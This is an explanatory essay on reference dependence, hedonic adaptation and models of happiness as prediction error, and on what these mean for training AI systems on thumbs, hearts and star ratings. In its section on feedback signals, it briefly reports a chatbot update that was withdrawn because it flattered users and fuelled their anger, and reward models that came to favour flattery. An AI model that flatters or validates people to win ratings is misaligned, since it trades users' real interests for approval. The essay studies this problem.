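# Reference Dependence, Adaptation and Learning Human Welfare from Satisfaction Signals

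## Satisfaction signals, reference points and adaptation

Reference dependence means that the value a person feels in an outcome, or gives it when choosing, depends on its distance from a reference point, the level against which the person judges it as a gain or a loss. Adaptation means that a feeling or a rating fades while its cause persists. Psychologists and economists have studied both for decades, mostly in relation to money, health and consumer goods. Both now matter for artificial intelligence too, because developers train many AI systems on satisfaction signals, which are records of how pleased a person is at or near the moment of use, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up or a happiness report.

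If a person's satisfaction rating depends on what they expected and fades as they get used to their situation, a high rating may mean only that their situation has just improved. Someone whose situation has been very good for months may give a middling rating. It is therefore an open question when ratings can still serve as a target for optimisation, and the answer depends partly on how developers use them.

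### From a thumbs-up to a training target

Chatbot users give some signals deliberately and others simply by continuing to chat. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tuned the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tried to predict five things a user might do after a reply: continue the conversation within ten minutes, send a "love" emoji, give a thumbs-up, give a thumbs-down, or write feedback. Their ultimate goal was to raise the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth was the average share of periods in a test week in which a user engaged at all, and depth was the total activity of those who did. The live signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, and for the main training signal the team relied on trained annotators who picked the more engaging of two replies.

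A choice between two replies is a pairwise preference, and it is the usual raw material of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for fitting a language model to what people like. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, walk through a small example. A user asks a chatbot whether it knows who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the user prefers that answer. From a large set of such choices developers train a reward model, a model that predicts human ratings or preferences, here by giving each answer a single score. The customary formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

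P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

R_A and R_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the choices people made. The developers then have the chatbot write answers, score them with the reward model, and make high-scoring answers more likely. They usually add a penalty for differing too much from the chatbot's earlier behaviour, because the reward model is imperfect and hard optimisation tends to produce answers that it scores too highly.

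The formula depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so comparisons can identify only relative rewards, as Liu and colleagues point out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, makes the same point by calling a reward model a proxy and not an absolute measurement device. So even before we consider any psychology, the target has no natural zero, and no particular score means "this person is well served".

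Hearts and thumbs need a slightly different training method, because the user reacts to a single answer rather than comparing several. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used heart reactions, which users of the Meta AI chatbot gave to about 0.1% of its messages. They built a set of a million examples, with the share of hearts raised to 10%, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability that an answer would receive a heart. They then trained the chatbot using that probability alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the baseline, and a version with a lighter weight received 9.7% more.

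Han and colleagues call hearts practical proxies for satisfaction and do not claim to have optimised satisfaction itself. They defend the choice partly with data on which users came back. A rise of ten percentage points in a new user's rate of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is a reasonable check, but coming back is also only a behavioural proxy for satisfaction.

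OpenAI similarly included a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before launch, the company tested the update against the existing model with a small number of users, comparing thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Those users seemed to like the update. OpenAI withdrew it within days of launch because the model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with the chatbot change over time.

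Meta's live tests of its chat characters each ran for seven days. If users' delight at a new model takes two months to wear off, a seven-day test will measure that delight before much of it has faded.

### What people choose, what they feel, and how well they fare

All of these signals are proxies, and it is easy to confuse the things they might measure. In *Back to Bentham*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguish two meanings of the economic term "utility". Decision utility is the value of an outcome as shown by people's choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels while a person lives through it, which is closer to the pleasure and pain that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote about.

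Their example is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one that works normally and one that gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. The two toasters have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

Kahneman and Sugden (2005) argue that people underestimate how far they will adapt to changed circumstances. Their forecasts of how things will feel are therefore biased, and so are the choices they base on those forecasts.

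Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin use the term remembered utility for a rating that someone gives after an experience, and they report that it matches the experience rather loosely. In one study they describe, colonoscopy patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and afterwards rated the whole procedure. The overall rating had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of the worst moment and the final moments, but only 0.03 with the length of the procedure, although some procedures lasted far longer than others. In a further trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute longer than necessary for half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came just before, and the patients who had it rated the procedure better as a group.

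So a retrospective rating can rise even when total discomfort rises, without any shift in expectations. Endings also distort chatbot data. Nie and colleagues found that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good-nights are common, so a reward model trained on thumbs comes to favour flattery. They decided not to train directly on these signals and kept two of them to help select examples.

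Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person, and philosophers disagree about what it consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a standard division of theories of welfare into three families, which *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists hold that the best thing for someone is whatever would make their life happiest. Desire theorists hold that it is whatever would best fulfil the person's desires over their whole life. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, perhaps including friendship or knowledge, are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.

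Experienced utility is close to what a hedonist cares about, and some writers, at times including Kahneman, treat happiness over a period as a sum or average of felt moments. Decision utility looks more like evidence about desires, but it fits the desire theory poorly. On the usual version of that theory, a desire counts as fulfilled when the desired thing happens, whether or not anyone feels fulfilled, and people often choose without knowing what they are getting. A thumbs-up has no straightforward place on an objective list. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin say their analysis applies where a separate value judgment has already made experience the relevant standard, and they leave that judgment to others.

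### One outcome, two reference points

The best-known formula for reference dependence comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979 to explain how people choose between gambles. Older theory assumed that people compare states of total wealth, which Kahneman and Tversky (1984) call psychologically unrealistic. Someone offered a $20 bet on a coin toss thinks of winning or losing $20, not of two slightly different levels of total wealth. They therefore propose that people assign subjective value to changes in wealth rather than to final states.

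Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, supplied the numbers that most later writers use. Let x be the distance of an outcome from the reference point. Its value is then:

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss (x < 0)

The exponent of 0.88 makes each further dollar count for slightly less as the gain or loss grows. The multiplier of 2.25 expresses loss aversion, the heavier weight given to a loss than to a gain of the same size. (The full theory also has a part about how people treat probabilities, which does not matter here.)

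Suppose a worker receives a bonus of $500. If the worker expected $400, the outcome is a gain of 100, with a value of 100^0.88, or about 57.5. If the worker expected $600, the same $500 is a loss of 100, with a value of about −129.5. The value depends only on the difference between the actual and expected amounts, so a bonus of $5,100 to someone who expected $5,000 also has a value of about 57.5.

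Losses outweigh gains in all the estimates discussed here, but by how much is far from settled. The 2.25 is a median from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between gambles and sure sums of money in three one-hour sessions. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024), a Healthcare Economist blog post, compares this with two lower pooled estimates from earlier work, 1.31 from 17 studies of lotteries with gains and losses and 1.49 in the basic model from 33 studies of brand choice. The disappointed worker's value would be about −112 with 1.955 and about −75 with 1.31.

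A more basic problem is that prospect theory describes choices, not feelings. Tversky and Kahneman present it as a model of choice, and their data are students' choices, not reports of how a loss felt. In *Objective happiness*, Kahneman later warned that inferring actual experience from preferences is risky, and suggested that the imbalance between losses and gains is perhaps more pronounced in decisions than in experience. The 2.25 figure therefore describes decision utility, and may not hold generally even there. Using it in a model of star ratings assumes that it also applies to ratings, which needs separate evidence.

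The theory also takes the reference point as given. Tversky and Kahneman say they had no formal theory of framing, the step in which a person settles what counts as a gain or a loss. Understanding how ratings change over weeks or months requires a rule for how the reference point moves.

### How the reference point moves

The psychologist Harry Helson proposed such a rule in the 1940s. He called the level of a stimulus that produces no response the adaptation level, and took it to be the average of all the levels a person had met before. In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied this line of thought to happiness in an essay titled "Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society", which gave the language the phrase "hedonic treadmill". People who keep bettering their circumstances, on this picture, raise their expectations at the same pace and end up no happier, much as a walker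 on a treadmill gets nowhere. (Brickman went on to co-author the famous study of lottery winners.)

A plain average has an obvious flaw, which Frederick and Loewenstein, in *Hedonic Adaptation*, illustrate with restaurants: a fancy dinner last year should not shape tonight's expectations as much as one last week. The version that researchers have widely used since then gives recent experience more weight. It takes two lines:

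s_t = q_t − r_t

r_(t+1) = r_t + a × (q_t − r_t)

Here q is the quality of the thing on a scale that does not depend on the person's expectations, r is the reference point, and s is the satisfaction signal. The subscript t marks the period. The adaptation rate a, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap between the reference point and the present level that closes each period.

Take someone whose AI assistant has worked at a quality of 50 for so long that 50 has become normal. The assistant improves to 60 and stays there. With a = 0.5, half of the remaining gap closes each period:

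| Period | Quality (q) | Reference point (r) | Signal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| 3 | 60 | 57.5 | 2.5 |

The improvement of 10 lasts, but the signal halves each period. For any adaptation rate a, the signal in period t after the change is 10 × (1 − a)^(t−1), so how quickly it fades depends heavily on a. With a = 0.1, the signal is still above 5 in the seventh period. With a = 1 it vanishes after one period, and with a = 0 it never fades.

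If the assistant slips back to 50 in period 4, the signal is −8.75, because the reference point has risen to 58.75. The person is now annoyed by the same service that used to draw a neutral response. Frederick and Loewenstein get the same kind of reversal with an imagined encyclopedia salesman, also with a = 0.5. He is at +2 when he makes five sales on Tuesday after a long run of three-sale days, but at −1 when he makes five on Friday, because he sold twelve on Wednesday.

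A side-by-side choice between two answers partly avoids this problem. If the person judges both answers at the same moment against the same reference point, the reference point cancels out, since (q_A − r) − (q_B − r) = q_A − q_B. This is an advantage of pairwise preferences over thumbs and stars. But as the Bradley–Terry formula already implies, a comparison doesn't measure how good either answer is for the person in absolute terms.

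The two-line rule is a simplification, and Frederick and Loewenstein list many ways it can go wrong. Some experiences, such as eating an average pizza, are pleasant in themselves. To account for this, they suggest adding a constant, so that s = C + (q − r) and the signal settles at C instead of zero. This makes the rule more realistic but doesn't recover the lost information. In the example above, the signal would settle at the same C whether the assistant stayed at 50 or moved to 60.

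Memory can also hold a reference point in place. Frederick and Loewenstein cite memoirs of Russian émigrés who lost their fortunes in 1917 and felt poor for the rest of their lives because they still compared everything with what they had once owned. Anticipation can move a reference point in advance. The income people call sufficient depends partly on what they expect to earn later. Similarly, an announcement that a better chatbot is coming next month might lower ratings of the current one. Michal Strahilevitz and Loewenstein have proposed that the adaptation rate varies, with people adapting faster to improvements than to deteriorations. The signal from a lasting gain would then fade sooner than the signal from a lasting loss.

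Frederick and Loewenstein distinguish a shift in the reference point from desensitisation, in which a person responds less to everything. They imagine a man locked in a seven-foot cell. At first he is so miserable that a nine-foot cell seems hardly better. Once seven feet has become normal, he feels less wretched and would work quite hard for the extra two feet. A desensitised man also feels less wretched, but he has stopped caring about the larger cell too. If each man reported his mood once a day, both sets of reports would drift towards neutral. Some feelings, such as irritation at a disliked roommate, grow with exposure instead of fading.

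In *Objective happiness*, Kahneman also suggests that some of the evidence for a hedonic treadmill may come from what he calls a satisfaction treadmill, in which people raise the standard they apply before declaring themselves satisfied. If so, a person could still feel as good as in the first week but report lower satisfaction.

Even with a single known rate and none of these complications, the rule creates an inference problem. A log of 10, 5, 2.5 fits a person who is getting used to a permanently better assistant. It fits equally well a person who never adapts, whose reference point stays at 50 while the assistant's quality falls from 60 to 55 to 52.5. The first person has kept the whole improvement and the second has lost three quarters of it, but a machine with only these numbers cannot distinguish the two cases.

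## Models in which happiness reports news, not level

The two-line rule assumes that the reference point moves, but its user must choose how fast. Several economists and computer scientists have tried to derive the movement from something more basic, such as what a person expects or what helps a creature choose well. In their models, a feeling mostly reflects news, meaning the gap between what happened and what the person expected. Some of the models also include a part that lasts after the news has worn off, and how much we can learn about level from a satisfaction signal depends on that part.

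### Expectations as the reference point

Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, keep the loss aversion of prospect theory but add a term for level and a theory of where the reference point comes from. A person's utility is:

u(c | r) = m(c) + n(c | r)

Here c is what the person gets and r is the reference point. The term m(c) is consumption utility, the value of the outcome whatever the person expected. The term n(c | r) is gain–loss utility, which depends on the difference between m(c) and m(r). In the simplest version:

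n(c | r) = η × [m(c) − m(r)] for a gain

n(c | r) = η × λ × [m(c) − m(r)] for a loss

The number η is the weight the person puts on gains and losses in general, and λ, which is greater than 1, measures loss aversion.

Kőszegi and Rabin assume that the reference point is what the person recently believed they would get. They admit that this assumption is extreme, but it explains cases that the usual reference point, the status quo, cannot. For example, someone who expected a painful dental procedure may feel a gain on learning that they don't need it, although nothing they own has changed.

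People usually expect several possible outcomes, so in the model they compare the actual outcome with each of them, weighted by its probability. Suppose utility is measured in dollars, η is 1 and λ is 2, and someone expects an even chance of $0 or $100. If they get $100, they gain 100 relative to the $0 outcome, which had a probability of one half, so the gain adds 50 for a total of 150. If they get nothing, the equivalent loss counts double, for a total of −100. The average is 25. A certain and fully expected $50 would give 50, because there is nothing to gain or lose relative to expectations.

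Gain–loss utility is therefore zero when people get exactly what they were sure of getting, and negative on average when they were unsure. People still get consumption utility in both cases. A user who fully expects and gets an assistant of quality 60 has higher utility than one who fully expects and gets an assistant of quality 50. Their ratings will differ if people rate their total utility, but both will be neutral if people rate only the gain or loss. Kőszegi and Rabin's theory is about choices, so it doesn't settle which of these a star rating measures.

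They complete the model by assuming that people correctly predict both their circumstances and their own behaviour. A plan is a personal equilibrium if the person would still want to carry it out once they expect to. If a pair of shoes is worth $1 to a shopper, and η and λ are as before, a shopper who expected to buy them will pay up to $1.50, because going home without them would feel like a loss. A shopper who expected not to buy them will pay only up to about 67 cents, because spending the money would now feel like a loss. At any known price between these two, buying and not buying are both personal equilibria.

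If the shopper picks the better of the two plans, though, the price at which they stop buying is exactly $1. Kőszegi and Rabin prove more generally that when all the options are certain and people choose the best plan they would stick to, they choose whatever has the highest consumption utility, regardless of loss aversion. So in a predictable world, choices can still reveal which option is better, even though nobody feels any gain or loss.

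### A measuring instrument with a limited range

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, drop the level term. They treat happiness as a measuring instrument that people use to rank possible actions, and ask what instrument evolution would favour. Their 2005 draft contains the full argument, which compares evolution to an employer who designs a bonus scheme for a worker.

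Their worker is a hunter-gatherer deciding where to look for fruit. Her output y is the expected yield of her plan plus a random amount of luck. Afterwards she feels happiness H(y), and she chooses between plans by how happy she expects each to make her. Two limits apply:

- Happiness has a highest and a lowest possible value, which we can call 1 and 0, because a finite brain can produce only so much reward.
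- She cannot distinguish two plans if the difference in expected happiness is smaller than some threshold ε. She then picks at random among the plans that seem equally good.

Either limit alone would be harmless. If she could detect every difference in happiness, any happiness function that rises with output would lead her to the best plan. If happiness had an unlimited range, evolution could make it rise so steeply that she would notice even tiny differences. With both limits, it matters where in the range of outputs happiness rises.

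Let f₁(y) be the probability density of output under the best plan, and f₂(y) the density under a slightly worse plan that she can only just tell apart from it. The difference in expected happiness between the two plans is:

∫ H(y) × [f₁(y) − f₂(y)] dy

The best happiness function H makes this difference as large as possible. Since H must lie between 0 and 1, it equals 1 wherever the bracket is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. Rayo and Becker assume that luck has a single-peaked distribution, such as the normal distribution, so the two densities cross only once. Outputs above the crossing are more likely under the better plan, and outputs below it are more likely under the worse plan. The best H therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at the crossing. As ε shrinks towards zero, the two plans become more alike, and the crossing approaches the expected output of the best plan.

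Suppose the best plan yields 10 pieces of fruit on average and a worse one yields 9, each with a standard deviation of 2 due to luck. If happiness rose in a straight line from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 100 pieces, the two plans would differ in expected happiness by 0.01. If happiness instead jumped from 0 to 1 at 9.5 pieces, the better plan would exceed that level about 60% of the time and the worse one about 40%, a difference of about 0.20 in expected happiness. A gatherer who can't detect differences smaller than 0.05 would notice only the second difference.

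If the season improves and the two plans yield 50 and 49, a threshold still at 9.5 would leave her fully happy with either plan, and her happiness would no longer help her choose between them. The threshold has to move up to about 49.5. Rayo and Becker compare this to a pupil opening in the dark to make small differences in brightness visible.

In their simplest example over time, conditions drift at random, so yesterday's output is the best predictor of today's and serves as the threshold. The gatherer is happy if and only if she does better than yesterday. If she is already choosing the best plan, her output changes from day to day only because of luck, and her expected happiness is the same in every period, regardless of her past output. If good and bad luck are equally common, she is happy on half of her days whether the land yields 10 pieces of fruit or 50.

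When older outputs also help to predict the next one, the best threshold is a weighted average of past outputs. The two-line rule is a special case in which the weights shrink by a constant proportion with each earlier period. In Rayo and Becker's model, the adaptation rate therefore depends on how much older outputs help with prediction. People should adapt quickly when recent conditions best predict the next period, and slowly when a longer record predicts better.

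The same logic applies to comparison with other people. If everyone's harvest depends partly on the weather, the neighbours' output helps separate the effect of a gatherer's own choices from that of the weather, so the threshold should depend on it. A lasting rise in the neighbours' output makes her less happy at first. The effect fades after a period, once their earlier success also enters the calculation.

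Rayo and Becker note that if extreme happiness were physically taxing, the best happiness function would be a smooth S-shaped curve, steepest around the reference point, instead of a sharp step. The rise would also be more gradual if people knew things about their surroundings that evolution could not build into the function. But with a smooth curve centred on expected output, happiness would still mostly reflect whether things went better or worse than expected.

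### Happiness as prediction error

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reach a similar result from computer science. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that receives a number, called its reward, after each action and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. They want a formal definition of happiness that fits ordinary intuitions and can be compared with human data, and they leave aside whether such a program feels anything.

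The obvious definition would be that happiness is reward, but they reject it. Adding 1,000 to every reward leaves the agent's problem exactly as it was, since the same actions are still best by the same margin. If happiness were reward, the agent would nonetheless have become far happier. They propose this instead:

happiness = R + γ × W(h′) − W(h)

R is the reward the agent has just received. W is the agent's estimate of the total reward still to come, h is its history before this step and h′ is its history afterwards. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Researchers call the whole expression the temporal difference error. It is a form of prediction error, the difference between what was received and what was expected, and many learning algorithms use it to correct W.

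The formula splits into two parts, where E stands for what the agent expected just before the step:

happiness = [R − E(R)] + γ × [W(h′) − E(W(h′))]

Daswani and Leike call the first bracket the "payout" and the discounted change in outlook the "good news". In one of their examples, Mary gets a free drink on a budget flight just before the crew announce that the engines have failed. The drink is a positive payout, but her outlook has become much worse, so she is unhappy overall. In another, a woman in a drug trial feels intense pleasure after every injection. The pleasure is evidence that she is getting the real drug, which will harm her in the long run, so she is unhappy even as her rewards rise.

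Their central result is that an agent that knows its world has an expected happiness of zero. The proof is short. Let V(h) be the true expected value of all future rewards, discounted, for an agent with history h. This total consists of the next reward and everything after it, so by definition:

V(h) = E[R + γ × V(h′) | h]

An agent that knows its world has correct estimates, so W = V. Its expected happiness at the next step is then:

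E[R + γ × V(h′) − V(h) | h] = V(h) − V(h) = 0

The result holds for every history and every way of behaving, however good or bad the world is. For example, if two agents with γ = 0.9 receive rewards of 1 and 100 at every step, their correct estimates of the future are 10 and 1,000. The poor agent's happiness is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, and the rich agent's is 100 + 900 − 1,000 = 0.

If the poor agent's reward unexpectedly doubles to 2 for good, and it learns this at once, its happiness jumps to 2 + 18 − 10 = 10. One point comes from the larger payout and nine from the good news about future rewards. At the next step, its happiness is back to zero. An agent that learns gradually stays happy for longer. If it corrects its estimate by half of each prediction error, its happiness starts at 1 and then falls by 5% per step. Its satisfaction therefore fades at the same rate as it learns.

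An ignorant agent can stay happy for longer. Daswani and Leike trace happiness to luck and to pessimism, by which they mean expecting less than the world provides. Learning removes the pessimism, and luck averages out. A program that always assumed the worst would be happy at every step, but it would not act sensibly. If an agent instead knows how much reward the best possible behaviour would bring and judges itself against that, its expected happiness is zero or less. Suppose the rich agent can choose between 100 and 1 at each step and sometimes takes the 1 to explore. Each time it takes the 1, its happiness is 1 + 900 − 1,000 = −99, even though it is still much better off than the poor agent.

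Applied to people, the definition implies that everyone's happiness settles at zero, so it doesn't explain why some people are lastingly happier than others. Daswani and Leike acknowledge this and suggest that biology may set different baselines, or that people may learn to attach the words "feeling happy" to different levels. Their test of the formula on ratings from a smartphone game was inconclusive. Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, extended the idea to emotions in general, treating joy and distress as positive and negative temporal difference errors, and hope and fear as the anticipation of those errors.

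### News plus mood

Kimball and Willis (2023), in *Utility and Happiness*, allow for a component that lasts. In their model, how happy someone feels at time t is:

A_t = M_t + e(ι_t, ι_(t−1), ι_(t−2), …)

M is baseline mood, and e is elation, which depends on recent news about the person's life. They measure each piece of news as:

ι_t = L_t − E_(t−1)(L_t)

L is lifetime utility, the extent to which people get what they want, as judged by their choices. This includes what they want to happen after their death. The news ι is the change in a person's expected lifetime utility over the last period. If people form their expectations rationally, they can't foresee which way they will be surprised, so the news averages zero and has no trend. Elation then fades as people come to terms with each surprise.

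Suppose that elation equals the latest news plus half of the previous period's news and a quarter of the news from the period before that. One surprise worth 10 then produces elation of 10, 5 and 2.5 in successive periods, the same series that had two possible explanations under the two-line rule. A third explanation is that the person received one piece of good news about their whole life, which might have little to do with the assistant they are rating. Kimball and Willis therefore object to treating a brief movement in happiness as unimportant, since it may still carry important information about someone's long-term prospects.

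Baseline mood covers everything predictable about how a person feels. Kimball and Willis provisionally list genes, sleep, exercise, time with friends, social rank and the pleasantness of the current activity among its causes. They compare it to health, which people want and can act to improve, though they also want other things. If a better assistant makes a daily task more pleasant, it may raise baseline mood, and ratings could stay higher as long as the task remains pleasant. If the assistant helps someone finish a book that they care about but hate writing, the benefit may have no lasting effect on their mood.

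Kimball and Willis's main example of the difference is commuting. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer found that people with longer commutes were less happy, after controlling for fixed differences between individuals. They concluded that commuters wrongly predict what will make them happy. Kimball and Willis reply that few people would be surprised that commuting is unpleasant. Showing a mistake would require finding that commuters regret their choice, or would change it once they saw the evidence. Otherwise, they may be accepting a somewhat worse mood in exchange for a nicer home or a better school for their children. On this view, even the lasting part of reported happiness reflects only one of the things people want.

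The theory defines any persistent change in happiness as a change in baseline mood, so a change in ratings that never fades cannot refute it. Its firmest prediction is that people react when they learn of an event, not when it happens. Kimball and Willis point to findings that widowed people suffer a smaller and shorter drop in happiness after the death if they had advance notice of it, though some of the suffering may have come earlier, when they received the notice. They also show that if nobody could influence baseline mood, maximising happiness over time would be equivalent to maximising lifetime utility.

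Kőszegi and Rabin (2009) drew on an earlier version of this theory when they extended their own model over time in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*. In the extended model, people get utility from consumption in each period, plus gains and losses, again with loss aversion, from every change in their beliefs about present and future consumption. The reference point adjusts fully to the news by the next period, which corresponds to a = 1 in the two-line rule. Kőszegi and Rabin note that the model therefore cannot represent gradual adjustment.

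### Do agents with moving standards perform better?

Rayo and Becker's argument rests on the limits of perception. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether expectations and comparisons would also help an agent without those limits, simply because they make it learn faster. They trained simulated agents on a reward with three components:

f = w₁ × R + w₂ × (R − Q) + w₃ × (R − ρ)

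R is the objective reward, which the designer wants the agent to collect. Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it took, so the middle component subtracts what the agent expected. The last component subtracts ρ, an aspiration level chosen by the designer. For each environment, Dubey and colleagues searched over the weights and the aspiration level and picked the combination with which the agent collected the most objective reward.

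Most of the agents lived in a gridworld, a small simulated maze. In the version where conditions changed, it had 7 × 7 squares and one of them contained food, worth +1 for every step the agent spent there. Two squares contained poison, worth −1, and two more were traps that were hard to leave. Every 1,250 steps the food moved to another corner, and each agent lived for 5,000 steps. These are the average amounts of objective reward that the best agent of each type collected:

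| Reward used for learning | Objective reward collected |
|---|---|
| Objective reward only | 840 |
| Expectation only | 1,483 |
| Comparison with the aspiration level only | 2,669 |
| Expectation and comparison | 2,846 |

Dubey and colleagues explain the differences with a row of four squares that has food at one end. An agent that learns from objective reward alone learns to value the food square at 100, because it expects to collect food there for a long time. If the food moves, the agent needs many visits without food before it looks elsewhere. For an agent that uses expectation and comparison, the value settles at 1.04, and a visit to the now empty square produces a strongly negative signal, so the agent soon leaves. The aspiration level also drives exploration from the start. If the agent aspires to 0.95 and finds no food on a square, that square gets a negative value, and untried squares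 look better.

Most of the improvement in the table comes from the aspiration level, which stayed fixed during each agent's life in this experiment. Adding expectations, the component that adapts, raised the score from 2,669 to 2,846. In an equivalent maze where the food never moved, comparison alone scored 2,097 and adding expectations did not help. Expectations made a larger proportional difference in a larger maze with rarer rewards, raising the score from 103 to 130. The simulations therefore strongly support the idea that dissatisfaction encourages useful exploration, and give more modest support to the idea that adaptation helps.

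To connect the results to well-being, Dubey and colleagues assume that an agent's momentary happiness is its subjective reward f. On that assumption, the agents that collect the most tend to be moderately unhappy. Agents with very low aspirations are happy but perform badly. One with an aspiration of −0.1 gets a signal of +0.1 in every empty square, and will most likely never find the food. The clearest case is a simulation with ten slot machines whose payouts drifted constantly. The best agent raised its aspiration slightly at every step. It collected 34,609, compared with 32,220 for an agent that learned from objective reward alone, but its subjective reward kept falling, so an observer who saw only its happiness would have concluded that its life was getting worse.

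Some of this unhappiness follows from the definition. Subtracting a positive aspiration level from every reward lowers the total, just as adding a positive constant would raise it, so comparing totals between agents with different formulas doesn't show that one suffers more. The more useful result is that subjective and objective reward can move in opposite directions within a single agent's life.

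The advantage of aspirations also depends on the task and on the algorithm used for comparison. When the payouts of the slot machines stayed fixed, a standard algorithm that gives extra credit to machines it has rarely tried collected 4,876, while the best agent with aspirations collected 4,796. When all ten machines were nearly equally good, aspirations brought constant dissatisfaction and no extra reward. *Exploration Through Introspection* (2026) nonetheless adopts Dubey and colleagues' formula for happiness and adds a pain signal, so that an agent's well-being is its happiness minus a weighted estimate of whether it is in pain.

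Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, goes a step further and builds an agent's objective from prediction error itself. The aim is an agent that chooses its own goals and moves on once it has mastered them. An agent that maximises ordinary reward would stay at the end of a maze forever if the reward kept coming. Gershman instead proposes that it maximise the expected discounted sum of its future prediction errors:

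U = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …], where δ_t = R_t + γ × W(s_(t+1)) − W(s_t)

Here s_t is the agent's situation at step t, and the agent holds its estimates W fixed while it works out the sum. Each estimate then appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Only the rewards and the very first estimate remain:

U = V(s₀) − W(s₀)

So the agent seeks out situations that are better than it thinks. If the true value of a goal is 1,000 and the agent's estimate is 600, the goal is worth 400 to the agent. Once the estimate is correct, the goal is worth nothing to the agent, however good it is. Gershman links this to hedonic adaptation and to findings that people prefer a rising series of payments even when it adds up to less.

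Gershman recognises that an agent may still prefer better outcomes after it has learned everything, and so offers a mixture:

α × V + (1 − α) × U

When the estimates are correct, this reduces to α × V. If α is 0.2, a fully understood goal with a value of 1,000 is still worth 200. Gershman says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm and leaves open how well it would work with a very large number of possible goals.

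### What remains when nothing is surprising

Imagine two users who have had the same assistant for years. One user's assistant has a steady quality of 50 and the other's a steady 60, and both know exactly what to expect. All of these models include a response to surprise, and neither user has anything to be surprised about. The models disagree about what is left:

| Model | Lasting difference between the two signals |
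|---|---|
| Kőszegi and Rabin, gain–loss utility only | None |
| Kőszegi and Rabin, total utility | The full difference in consumption utility |
| Rayo and Becker | None |
| Daswani and Leike | None |
| Kimball and Willis | Only the effect of quality on baseline mood |
| Dubey and colleagues, expectation only | Almost none |
| Dubey and colleagues, comparison with a fixed aspiration | The full difference, if both users have the same aspiration |
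| Gershman's mixture | A fraction α of the difference in value |

A fixed standard that both users share cancels out of the comparison between them. The information disappears only when the standard moves towards the person's own situation. A developer who reads ratings as a measure of quality is therefore assuming that people's standards stay fixed, or that ratings contain a lasting component of known size. None of these models specifies that size. Kimball and Willis leave the causes of baseline mood to future research, and Gershman's α is a free parameter that may differ from person to person.

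The arguments from usefulness can't fill the gap either. Rayo and Becker prove that a step-shaped happiness function would be best for a creature with certain limits, but this doesn't show that human brains have those limits or that evolution found the best solution. They restrict their argument to traits that helped our ancestors and that we still have. Dubey and colleagues found their reward functions by a deliberate search in small artificial worlds, and they warn against generalising from these to real life. Kimball and Willis favour the view that elation makes people stop and think about what went right, but they call any claim about its purpose highly speculative. They add that parts of baseline mood may have no function.

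All of these proposed purposes lead to feelings that fade, so we cannot determine which is right by observing that feelings fade. Testing more specific predictions might help. If happiness is prediction error, a reward that someone fully expects should not make them happier when it arrives, and two people who receive the same reward should feel differently if one of them expected more. An experimenter can test both predictions by controlling what people expect and asking them every few minutes how they feel.

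## What a machine learns by maximising satisfaction

A machine can learn to choose better plans from ratings if those plans receive higher total ratings than worse ones, even if the ratings don't measure how happy anyone is. Ratings that record only changes in happiness can meet this requirement, but only under conditions that are easily violated.

### When changes add up to the right answer

Start with the fastest adaptation, a = 1 in the two-line rule. The reference point is then always last period's quality, and the signal is s_t = q_t − q_(t−1). Suppose a machine maximises the discounted total of these signals, with each period counting β times as much as the one before. (β is the discount factor that Daswani and Leike call γ.)

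Each quality level affects the total twice. It raises the signal in its own period, and it lowers the signal one period later, when it has become the standard. The later effect counts only β times as much, so a share of 1 − β is left over:

Σ β^t × s_t = (1 − β) × Σ β^t × q_t − q_(−1)

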